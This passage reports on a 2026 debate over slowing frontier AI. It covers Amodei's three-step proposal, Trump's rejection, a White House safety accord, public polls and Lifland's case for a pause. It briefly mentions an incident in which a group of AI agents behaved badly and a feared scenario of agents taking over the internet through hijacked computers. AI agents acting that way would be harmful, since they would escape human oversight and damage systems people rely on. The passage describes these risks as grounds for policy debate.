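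Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take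 enough time to make each model safe. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

President Trump rejected it the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, and said the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

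On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but relies on the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The American public is more cautious than its government. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The 77% came from a question about slowing or stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. None of the questions mentioned cures that a slowdown might postpone, so the polls don't show how people would weigh those cures against safety.

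Trump's argument about China is strongest against the United States slowing down alone. If China kept going, it would move ahead once the slowdown had lasted longer than the American lead. But winning the race would not protect the winner from an AI system it could not control.

Amodei partly accepts the argument about rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are so great. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. He also proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argues that the risk isn't fixed, since developers can reduce it by building AI carefully.

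Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks making AI safe will take far longer than the American lead over China would last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.
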